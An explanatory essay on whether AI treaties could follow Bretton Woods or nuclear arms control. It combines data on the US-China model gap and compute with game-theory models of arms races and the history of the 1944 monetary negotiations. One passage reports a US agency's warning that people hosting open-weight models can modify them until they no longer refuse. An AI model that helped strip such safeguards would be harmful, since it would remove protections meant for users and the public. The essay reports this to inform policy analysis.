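# Could international agreements on AI follow Bretton Woods or nuclear arms control?

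## What is being compared, and who would have to agree

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between states about how they, and the companies under their laws, may build, sell or use AI systems. People who propose one usually have an older agreement in mind, such as the economic order that governments founded at Bretton Woods in 1944 or the treaties with which nuclear-armed rivals limited their weapons. It is an open question whether either could serve as a pattern for advanced AI. The views of the United States and China, which reached understandings on AI in September and November 2026, matter most.

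At Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, delegates from 44 countries agreed on rules for exchange rates and on two institutions, the International Monetary Fund and what became the World Bank. Governments tied their currencies to the US dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. The exchange-rate rules broke down in the early 1970s, but both institutions survive.

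Nuclear arms control is a set of agreements, many of them between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), that banned most kinds of nuclear test, capped missiles and warheads, and barred most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. It developed alongside nuclear deterrence, in which each side does not attack because it expects a devastating reply. The comparison with AI is already part of politics. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich recalls that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology.

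### Frontier AI, compute, open weights and export controls

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. This definition would be a problem in a treaty, because a rule written for "the frontier" would apply to different systems every few months and stop covering last year's. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was one of the strongest models in the world when it was released in December 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates it about equal to a free Chinese model from June 2026.

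Compute is the chips and computing operations that developers use to train and run AI systems. They count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ of these operations in 2023, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took a fifth as many. DeepSeek-V3.2 still scores higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, with 146 to GPT-4's 126. Regulators like compute because it is physical. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But as the DeepSeek figures show, the same amount of compute produces more capable systems each year, so a fixed limit on compute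 becomes less restrictive over time.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Companies such as OpenAI keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. A developer with an open-weights policy publishes the file, so anyone with suitable chips can copy, run and change the model. CAISI, for example, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran them on its own servers. The agency also warns that users who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompting, because they can alter the model until it no longer refuses. Once strangers have copies of the file, the developer cannot recall it, and neither can governments through a later agreement.

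Export controls are state restrictions on selling chips, chip-making equipment or AI models abroad. The United States uses them to slow Chinese AI development. By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Washington had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing capacity to Chinese customers. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) reportedly delayed its releases as a result.

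### Who holds the capability

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. A handful of companies built them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the Chinese side as a mix of technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a few start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of these Chinese firms publish the weights of their best models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even so, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, counts several organisations in each country near the frontier.

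Estimates differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. One measure is how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese ones do today. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April 2026, and its later finding on GLM-5.2 implies a lag of about six months.

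Test scores give a very different picture. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says the gap between top US and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark, with DeepSeek's newest model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

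Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Published tests can't separate the best models once they all score near the top, and developers may have trained on the questions. In CAISI's study of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October so that tests that are private or have hidden answers count for 60% of the score. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that on the new version, the best models with published weights scored 32 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. By late November the top American score was 65 and the top Chinese score was 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The percentage gaps on public tests therefore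 probably understate how far Chinese models are behind, and a lag of six to eight months is the better working figure.

Even that figure counts only publicly released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the American lead is really some two months longer, because US companies often keep their strongest models for internal use while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article also reports an estimate that the leading US developers have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers make up perhaps half of this through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for this split is thin. If it is roughly right, though, the pace of Chinese progress depends partly on American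 progress, which affects what either side would give up by slowing down.

The gap between closed and open models matters for a different reason. It measures how long only a few developers have a new capability. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The average Chinese lag is longer, at seven months, even though Chinese firms publish many of the strongest open models. This is probably because the Chinese average goes back to 2023 and includes much wider gaps. The delay for open models is also longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the top open model, GLM-5.3, matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test of a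 Chinese model released in July, likewise found the model well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

The supply of AI chips depends on fewer companies than the supply of models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train frontier AI. TSMC makes the most advanced of them, mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the high-speed memory. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what limits China, and that its abundant electricity and engineering talent do not make up for it. DeepSeek is moving to processors from the Chinese firm Huawei, so China's dependence on foreign chips may not last.

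Which countries would have to sign depends on what the agreement limits. Two governments have authority over nearly every developer close to the frontier, so a limit on building such systems looks more like a superpower arms treaty than like Bretton Woods, with its 44 delegations. A limit that relied on chips would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, as well as the Asian states whose data centres rent out capacity. A limit on what people do with AI would need many more countries, because something close to a breakthrough system is usually free to download within months.

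### What form an agreement could take

A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first binding treaty on AI. It is a framework convention, which sets out general obligations and leaves the detail to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does.

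In a political commitment, governments declare what they intend to do without accepting a legal duty to do it. The AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 are an example. A standing institution, such as the IAEA, has a staff, a budget and a mandate that outlast its founding meeting. Like-minded states can also form a club and agree on rules among themselves without waiting for rivals. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, did this in 2023 with its Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. A club can also put pressure on states outside it. Under one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, an international body would certify states that meet safety standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

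An informal understanding may have no agreed text. From late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from nuclear tests without a treaty, each expecting the others to do the same, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Legal form is therefore a poor guide to how much difference an agreement makes, though it does affect how hard the agreement is to leave and how long it takes to make. Röhrlich points out that the first international nuclear authority came more than a decade after the Second World War. Several generations of frontier AI would pass in that time.

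### How an argument from analogy works

The case for an IAEA for AI rests on an analogy. Its proponents argue that nuclear inspection worked because a bomb requires scarce material that only large plants can produce and that inspectors can measure. Frontier AI requires compute, which is also scarce and comes from a few large plants, so they conclude that inspection could work for AI too. The analogy supports this conclusion only if AI shares the features that made nuclear inspection work. Many differences between the two are irrelevant to this. Chips don't explode, for example, but that doesn't affect whether inspectors can count them. Other differences matter a great deal, such as how easily a finished model can be copied. Enriched uranium has to be made again for each new bomb, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can duplicate them at almost no cost.

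An analogy can also fail because it gets the old case wrong. Röhrlich thinks a common objection to the nuclear comparison, that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger while AI has had no such demonstration, oversimplifies the history. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading anyway. She adds that the instruments that came into force were the ones states would accept, not always the most foolproof ones. If so, judging the analogy means asking whether governments now have the same reasons to reach an agreement as governments did then, as well as which features uranium and chips share.

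The same four tests apply to the monetary and the nuclear case. The first is which states would judge themselves better off inside the agreement than outside it. For example, a freeze on AI development at present levels would spare both the United States and China some danger, but it would also keep China in second place.

The next point of comparison is which parties could break the agreement profitably before anyone noticed. For AI, these include companies as well as governments. A developer can already legally keep its best model for internal use, where outsiders cannot see what it can do.

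The United States and China may not be equally able to inspect each other's models. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own machines without permission from anyone in Beijing. A Chinese agency can't do the same with a closed American model. It can only query the publicly sold version, with the developer's safeguards on, or ask the developer for more access.

The last test is who could penalize a violator and whether they would be willing to. For AI, the most obvious penalty is to cut off chips. The United States can impose that on China, though American companies would lose some chip sales, but it cannot credibly impose it on itself. An agreement that relied on chip controls alone would therefore leave one party policing the other.

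## When the interests of rival states align

Whether a government benefits from joining an agreement depends largely on what its rival will do. Two states have aligned interests when they rank the possible outcomes in the same order, opposed interests when they rank them in reverse order, and mixed interests when they agree about some outcomes and disagree about others. ("Aligned" here describes the interests of states, not AI systems.) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of Russia and Japan, which have opposed interests over who owns the Kuril Islands because what one gets the other loses. But the dispute also costs both countries trade and investment, so each would gain from some settlement, and their interests overall are mixed.

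### Three games

Political scientists often describe mixed interests with simple games in which two states each choose to cooperate or defect, which in an arms race means to restrain themselves or to race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap the stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, but one who suspects that another will leave does better to chase a rabbit himself, and if he voices the suspicion, he gives the others a reason to suspect him. The stag hunt is also called the assurance game, because each side prefers restraint if and only if it is confident enough that the other will restrain itself.

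In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Jervis notes that a state in this game has two motives for defecting, the fear of being exploited and the hope of exploiting the other, whereas in the stag hunt it has only the fear. Defecting is rational if the states play only once, but if they expect to keep playing indefinitely, each can make its restraint conditional on the other's.

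In a deadlock, both sides prefer an open race to mutual restraint, so no treaty can help.

| Game | How each side ranks the outcomes, best first | Obstacle to mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Both restrain; race alone; both race; restrain alone | Doubt about the other side |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone; both restrain; both race; restrain alone | Doubt, and the temptation to cheat |
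| Deadlock | Race alone; both race; both restrain; restrain alone | Neither side wants it |

Jervis's larger subject is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, even if it intends no harm. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast. He thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, so states that can survive being cheated find it easier to cooperate. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb depended on how dangerous a Soviet lead would be. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union led for a while, while supporters believed a Soviet lead would be close to a catastrophe.

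### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. Whether one state races or both do, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves each state with −100 instead.

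At p = 0 this is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back.

The expected payoff from racing alone is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which falls below the 6 from mutual restraint once p passes 4/110, about 3.6%. Above that point, a state does best to hold back if its rival does. It still does best to race if its rival races, because holding back alone would give up the benefits and leave it exposed to any catastrophe its rival causes. The higher risk has turned the game into an assurance game without making either state friendlier.

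At p = 5%, a state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 6 | −5 |
| State races | 4.5 | −1.2 |

Let q be the state's confidence that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 6q − 5(1 − q), or 11q − 5, and racing is worth 4.5q − 1.2(1 − q), or 5.7q − 1.2. Restraint is the better choice when 5.3q is more than 3.8, which requires q to be at least about 72%. A government that is 70% sure its rival will restrain itself should therefore still race, even though it would prefer that neither state raced. The state needs less confidence as the danger grows, from 91% at p = 4% to 34% at p = 10%.

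Disagreement about p can therefore block a deal between states with identical values. Suppose one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 2%. The second expects a payoff of 7.8 from racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it races whatever it thinks its rival will do. If the first government knows this, it races too. Both still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so the sceptical government might well sign a treaty, but it would cheat if it could do so unnoticed. Persuading it that the danger is greater would help more than reassuring it about its rival's intentions.

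Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, works in an assurance game by raising q. At p = 5%, a government that is 60% confident of its rival's restraint should race. If inspections raise its confidence to 80%, it should restrain itself, even though nobody's aims have changed. Jervis argues that inspection in general helps when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, but that even perfect inspection can't rule out the other side turning aggressive later. He also recommends breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaved before it risks more. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone is useless or worse, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint knows it can get the payoff of 10 by racing, so verification has to come with a penalty.

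A large prize for finishing first restores the dilemma. If racing alone is worth 20 instead of 10, its expected value at p = 5% is 14, compared with 6 for joint restraint. A state then does better by matching its rival's restraint only if p exceeds about 11.7%. The incentive to race therefore depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would be temporary or would settle the balance of power for good.

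The example also depends on a second racer adding no danger. If each racer instead has an independent 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, a joint race is worth −6.1, which is worse than the −5 from restraining alone. With the original prize of 10, each state should then restrain itself whatever its rival does. With a prize of 20, the game becomes what Jervis and others call Chicken, in which each side's best outcome is to race alone and its worst is a joint race. The greater shared danger then gives each government a reason to look reckless, because a side that convinces its rival it will never back down can force the rival to yield.

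### Relative gains

The example so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Realists, who emphasize power and insecurity in international relations, reject this assumption. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that liberal theorists had misunderstood why states find it hard to cooperate without a government above them. In his view, a state's security depends on how its capabilities compare with those of other states. In a passage quoted by his critic Lieshout, Grieco concludes that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large gains if it believes its partners are gaining more.

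Suppose that in the worked example, a state's payoff rises by k points for every point by which it leads its rival. At p = 5%, racing alone gives an expected lead of 9.5 points, so it is worth 4.5 + 9.5k. That exceeds the 6 from joint restraint when k is above about 0.16, so a fairly mild concern for relative position is enough to turn this assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 10%, k must be much higher, above about 0.78, because a catastrophe would wipe out the lead too.

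Grieco's critics accepted that relative gains could matter but disputed how often they do. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but much less when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints states face. He argued that governments worry about a rival's gains when circumstances would let the rival use those gains against them, even if they do not want to be ahead for its own sake.

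In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and that Powell's model was constructive but missed other reasons for sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows. This may not be very reassuring for frontier AI, because the developers closest to the frontier answer to two governments, and even Snidal expects relative gains to obstruct agreement when only two states are involved.

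Fearon, in an argument close to Powell's, treats the fear of relative gains as a commitment problem. This fear blocks a deal only if the states can't credibly promise not to use today's gains to extract more tomorrow, and also can't divide the gains in a way that preserves the current balance between them. Ordinary retaliation can't solve this problem, because the state that has fallen behind may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. The first condition probably holds for AI if a lead can be used to build the next, larger lead. The second depends on whether the leader can offer compensation, such as access to chips.

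### Bargaining first, then enforcement

Fearon mainly objects that these games leave out the negotiation. A treaty can nearly always be written in many ways, and states that all prefer some treaty to none can still disagree about which one. They have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them, and his model combines the two stages.

In the enforcement stage, two states keep an agreement for as long as neither sees the other cheat, and after that cooperation ends for good. A state will comply if

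rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ is the time its rival needs to detect and answer cheating, a is what it gains per year from undetected cheating, c is its yearly cost when cooperation fails, and z is its yearly benefit from the deal (between 0 and 1, with the rival getting 1 − z). Faster detection, more patience and a larger share all make compliance more likely.

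For illustration, suppose again that a is 2 and c is 1, and that the two states split the benefits equally. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the agreement survives if cheating is detected within 6.9 years. A state that gets only a fifth of the benefits will cheat if it expects to escape notice for more than 5.1 years. Inspectors have to work faster when AI is advancing faster, because governments that expect the technology to change everything may care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 100% a year, the equal split survives only if cheating is detected within about eight months.

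Patience slows the bargaining stage in Fearon's model, where each side holds out for its preferred terms and the first to give in gets the worse deal. The longer a deal will last, the more its terms are worth, and a patient state also loses less by waiting. Halving the rate at which states discount future gains doubles the expected delay. Earlier theorists had expected the opposite, that a long future together would make agreement easier. The model also suggests that governments would agree on a six-month pause on training more quickly than on a permanent regime, if they could enforce either. If they don't think they could, they have little reason to negotiate seriously.

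The early Cold War shows how hard it can be to tell a bargaining problem from deadlock. Fearon cites the historian Matthew Evangelista, who concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon thinks the same officials were holding out for better terms. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, which he thought gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". The distinction matters for forecasts about AI because a government that is holding out may settle once it doubts that waiting will get it better terms. Washington could reason about Chinese chip shortages much as Dulles did about Soviet industry.

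The terms of an agreement also determine whether it can sustain itself. In the worked example, both states got 6 from restraint, but a freeze at present levels would keep the United States ahead. Suppose the freeze is worth 8 to the United States and 4 to China. At p = 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5 to either of them, so the United States would keep the freeze if it trusted China to do so, while China would do slightly better by breaking it. China would have a reason to comply only if it put the risk above about 5.5%, compared with 1.8% for the United States. Some concession that brought the two shares closer together would make the freeze sustainable at 5%, even if neither government changed its estimate of the risk.

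### When more information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how carefully competitors behave when no agreement restrains them. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

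The model compares three situations: no team knows anyone's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For two teams and µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

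In this model, disaster is never more likely, and is usually less likely, when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Less enmity always reduces the risk, as does technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. More teams usually increase it. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80% even if none of them knows any team's capability. More teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because a weak team is then unlikely to win against many others.

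This is compatible with the argument that verification makes restraint easier, because the two concern different facts. Verification lets a government check whether its rival is keeping an agreement, while the race model is about how close the rival is. The American government's tests of Chinese models mostly provide the second kind of information. If both sides learn that the gap is narrow while nothing restrains either of them, the race model implies that the leader will take less care. It can't be used to judge whether publishing test results does more harm than good, because it includes no agreements and so leaves out any trust that information might build. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, which makes a narrow lead unusually valuable. In 2013 the paper could describe AI developers as more or less ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem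 was. Now that every major model is publicly ranked, developers are much closer to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities.

### Are the United States and China in the same race?

This assumes that both states want the same prize, which is disputed. Many American officials and executives believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will gain a lasting advantage over the rest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article, traces this belief through the Biden administration's controls on chip exports and the writings of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake.

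The article argues that this picture of China is wrong. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan it published in March 2026, the government promises only to explore paths towards general AI. It has not concentrated the country's compute in one place, as a state programme to build AGI would require. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that the Communist Party sees AI as a tool for meeting economic, political and social goals about five years ahead. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI.

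American companies also had reasons to talk up a race with China. They cited it to win defence contracts and to oppose regulation, including a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety tests. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

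The article is partisan because it draws on a forthcoming paper that its writer co-authored against the race narrative. It also includes a disclosure that Transformer's main funder has backed research groups that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's approach. Its evidence about Chinese policy is mostly public documents, which would not reveal a secret programme. According to the article, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American competitors. Chinese developers that stay within six to eight months of the frontier are competing for it in practice, whatever the official plans emphasise. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that Beijing has not publicly organised its policy around reaching AGI first. It doesn't establish that China would accept falling further behind.

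Even the US government has not always meant the same thing by winning the AI race. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Countries can share a market, and a lead in sales can be reversed, so being first matters less in this kind of contest than in one for permanent dominance. If China mainly wants AI for its factories and services, both governments could give up some work on frontier AI and lose less than is usually assumed. The harder bargaining would then be over chips and markets.

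A mistaken belief that a race is under way can also start one. In the example with p = 5%, a government that is less than 72% confident of its rival's restraint should race, and its rival, seeing this, should race as well. Jervis found similar reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building a line after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but it left out the possibility that neither would.

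### What two-player models leave out

The payoffs are the weakest part of any such model. Fearon observes that the theory doesn't specify how states rank the outcomes, so most of the work consists of arguing about the rankings and about what "cooperate" means in a given case. For AI, restraint could mean training no larger models, keeping finished ones off the market, or spending more on safety at the same pace. A state might be in an assurance game over one of these and in deadlock over another. The value of p is no easier to settle, because no government can measure it and a government that wants to race has a motive to believe it is low.

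Adding states can help in some ways and hurt in others. According to Snidal, relative gains matter less when more states are involved. Fearon notes that in talks among several parties, a state that holds out for better terms risks the others settling without it, which discourages delay. But this risk only applies to states whose participation isn't essential, and a limit on frontier AI needs both the United States and China. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more competing teams usually mean more danger, though the teams could equally be companies or countries.

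Treating a state as a single player is also a simplification, because a government may want restraint while its companies, army or legislature do not. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state has to judge whether its rival's next government will want what the current one wants.

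## What the Bretton Woods conference settled and why states accepted it

In the 1930s, governments faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma in trade. A country that devalued its currency made its exports cheaper and its imports more expensive, which moved jobs from its neighbours to itself. When the neighbours also devalued or raised tariffs, everyone sold less. In 1932 Britain and its dominions agreed at Ottawa to charge one another lower tariffs than they charged outsiders, a system called imperial preference. Germany and Japan also formed regional blocs. Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, recounts that US secretary of state Cordell Hull thought the Ottawa agreements had hurt the United States more than any other trade measure in his career, and that he saw such blocs as a root cause of the Second World War.

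The July 1944 conference was meant to prevent a repeat, but the delegates did little of the negotiating there. Mikesell's memoir of working as an economist at the US Treasury, *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994), describes the conference as mainly a drafting meeting. American and British experts, with Canadians mediating, had published a joint statement of principles that April, and these three delegations rejected most motions that conflicted with it. Many of the other industrial countries had only governments in exile, which had little authority. The remaining bargaining was mostly over the size of each country's quota in the new monetary fund.

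### How the system worked

Each member declared a par value for its currency in gold or US dollars and promised to keep the market rate close to it. The United States promised to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, so a currency with a fixed dollar rate also had a fixed value in gold. A country could change its par value to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" in its balance of payments, which is the record of its transactions with the rest of the world. The negotiators never defined the phrase. In 1949, Britain devalued the pound from $4.03 to $2.80.

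A country that imports more than it exports struggles to hold a fixed exchange rate, because its central bank has to keep buying its own currency with gold or foreign money. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent members foreign currency to give them time to recover without devaluing or blocking imports. Each member paid in a quota, a quarter of it in gold (or a tenth of the member's gold and dollar holdings, if that was less) and the rest in its own currency. It could then borrow up to a quarter of its quota each year. Votes also depended largely on quotas. The Soviet Union's quota of $1.2 billion, for instance, let it borrow $300 million a year and gave it 12.5% of the votes, compared with 13.5% for Britain and 28.3% for the United States. Any change in quotas needed four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block one alone.

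Harry Dexter White, who led the American planning at the Treasury, decided roughly what the biggest quotas should be before there was a formula for them. In April 1943 he asked Mikesell for one that would give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain half as much, and the Soviet Union and China the next two places. Four days later Mikesell had this:

quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

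Here Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports, and X is average exports. Only the United States and Britain had official figures for national income, so Mikesell estimated the others, and he admits to taking some liberties. Even then he could not get China above France, which the formula gave $700 million to $800 million. The Treasury overrode the formula, and France received $450 million, less than China did. When Pierre Mendès France, the head of the French delegation, demanded an explanation, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau told him that President Roosevelt had promised China fourth place.

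The future World Bank was to lend mainly for specific projects. A fifth of its capital was available for lending, and the rest was a guarantee that the Bank could call on if borrowers defaulted. Only members of the Fund could join the Bank, and Mikesell often had the impression that White saw the Bank mainly as "the bait" for joining the Fund.

### Who has to adjust

If some countries run deficits, others must run surpluses, and either side can close the gap. A deficit country can spend less or devalue its currency, while a surplus country can spend more, let its currency rise or open its markets. Under the gold standard, the pressure fell on deficit countries, which lost gold and had to accept falling prices and unemployment. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led the British planning, wanted surplus countries to share that pressure.

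His International Clearing Union would have kept members' accounts in a new currency, the bancor. A deficit country would automatically receive an overdraft up to its quota, and surplus countries would receive matching credits. Both would pay charges if their balances grew by more than a quarter of their quotas in a year, so a surplus country with a quota of $8 billion would start to pay once it added more than $2 billion. Their duties were still unequal, because once a balance passed half the quota, the governing board could require a debtor to devalue before it borrowed more but could only discuss remedies with a creditor.

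White instead proposed a fund of fixed size, in which a creditor could lose no more than it had subscribed and paid no charge for running a surplus. The Americans expected to be the main creditor after the war, and they worked out the worst case under Keynes's plan. Keynes had suggested quotas of 75% of prewar trade, about $38 billion in total and perhaps $8 billion for the United States. If every other country borrowed to its limit and spent the money on American goods, the United States would have to extend $30 billion in credit, about 11 times its eventual quota in the Fund. Critics replied that Canada and Latin America would also have surpluses, and that Washington could limit its exports. But the American negotiators were sure Congress would never accept such an open-ended obligation.

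The British gave up the principle of unlimited creditor liability in September 1943. Lionel Robbins, one of their negotiators, later wrote that "the rest was a compromise between essentially friendly negotiators". Keynes still tried to turn White's accounting unit, the Unitas, into money that every member had to accept. White refused, because the United States would again have had to supply dollars for everyone else's borrowing. His own plan contained one provision against a persistent creditor. If the Fund ran short of a currency, it could declare it scarce, and members could then discriminate against the country that issued it. White assured the other delegations that this would never happen to the dollar.

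The United States had bargaining power largely because Britain had poor alternatives. Ikenberry thinks Britain would have found it very difficult and costly to build a separate system around the empire, and some British officials valued that option mainly as a threat. Britain also depended on American wartime supplies under the Lend-Lease programme, and in Article VII of the aid agreement it had already promised to work towards ending trade discrimination. The United States needed an agreement less urgently, so in practice the limit on any agreement was what Congress would ratify.

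### What Britain conceded and received

Britain gave up the Clearing Union and, at least in principle, the empire's protected trade and payments. In return it got more control over its exchange rate than White had first offered. His original draft required three-quarters of the votes for any change in par value, which would have given the United States a veto. Britain also kept the right to control capital movements and gained a transition period in which it could keep restricting payments. British economists cared about these freedoms because they blamed the country's return to gold in 1925 for years of economic misery.

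The Fund was too small to cover Britain's postwar shortage of dollars, and Parliament was unlikely to ratify the agreement without a separate American loan. Mikesell describes this as a hidden agenda throughout the negotiations. In September 1945 Keynes asked for $6 billion, preferably as a gift. In July 1946 Congress approved a loan of $3.75 billion at 2% interest, repayable in 50 annual instalments from 1951. The loan helped to secure British membership, but its main condition was that Britain make newly earned sterling convertible into dollars within a year, much sooner than the Fund required. Britain did so in July 1947, lost dollars rapidly and suspended convertibility after five weeks.

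### Why governments agreed

American dominance best explains whose plan won. At the first meeting of the Fund and the Bank, in Savannah in March 1946, the US delegation put through decisions that Washington had already made. But the United States was also the stronger party in 1941, and Keynes still refused when the State Department pressed for free trade. Ikenberry argues that American power explains why the postwar world economy was open, but not why it took a form that left governments room to pursue full employment. The US government also could not rely on Congress. Hamilton, in an October 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that opposition in Congress and the British Parliament stopped a planned International Trade Organization.

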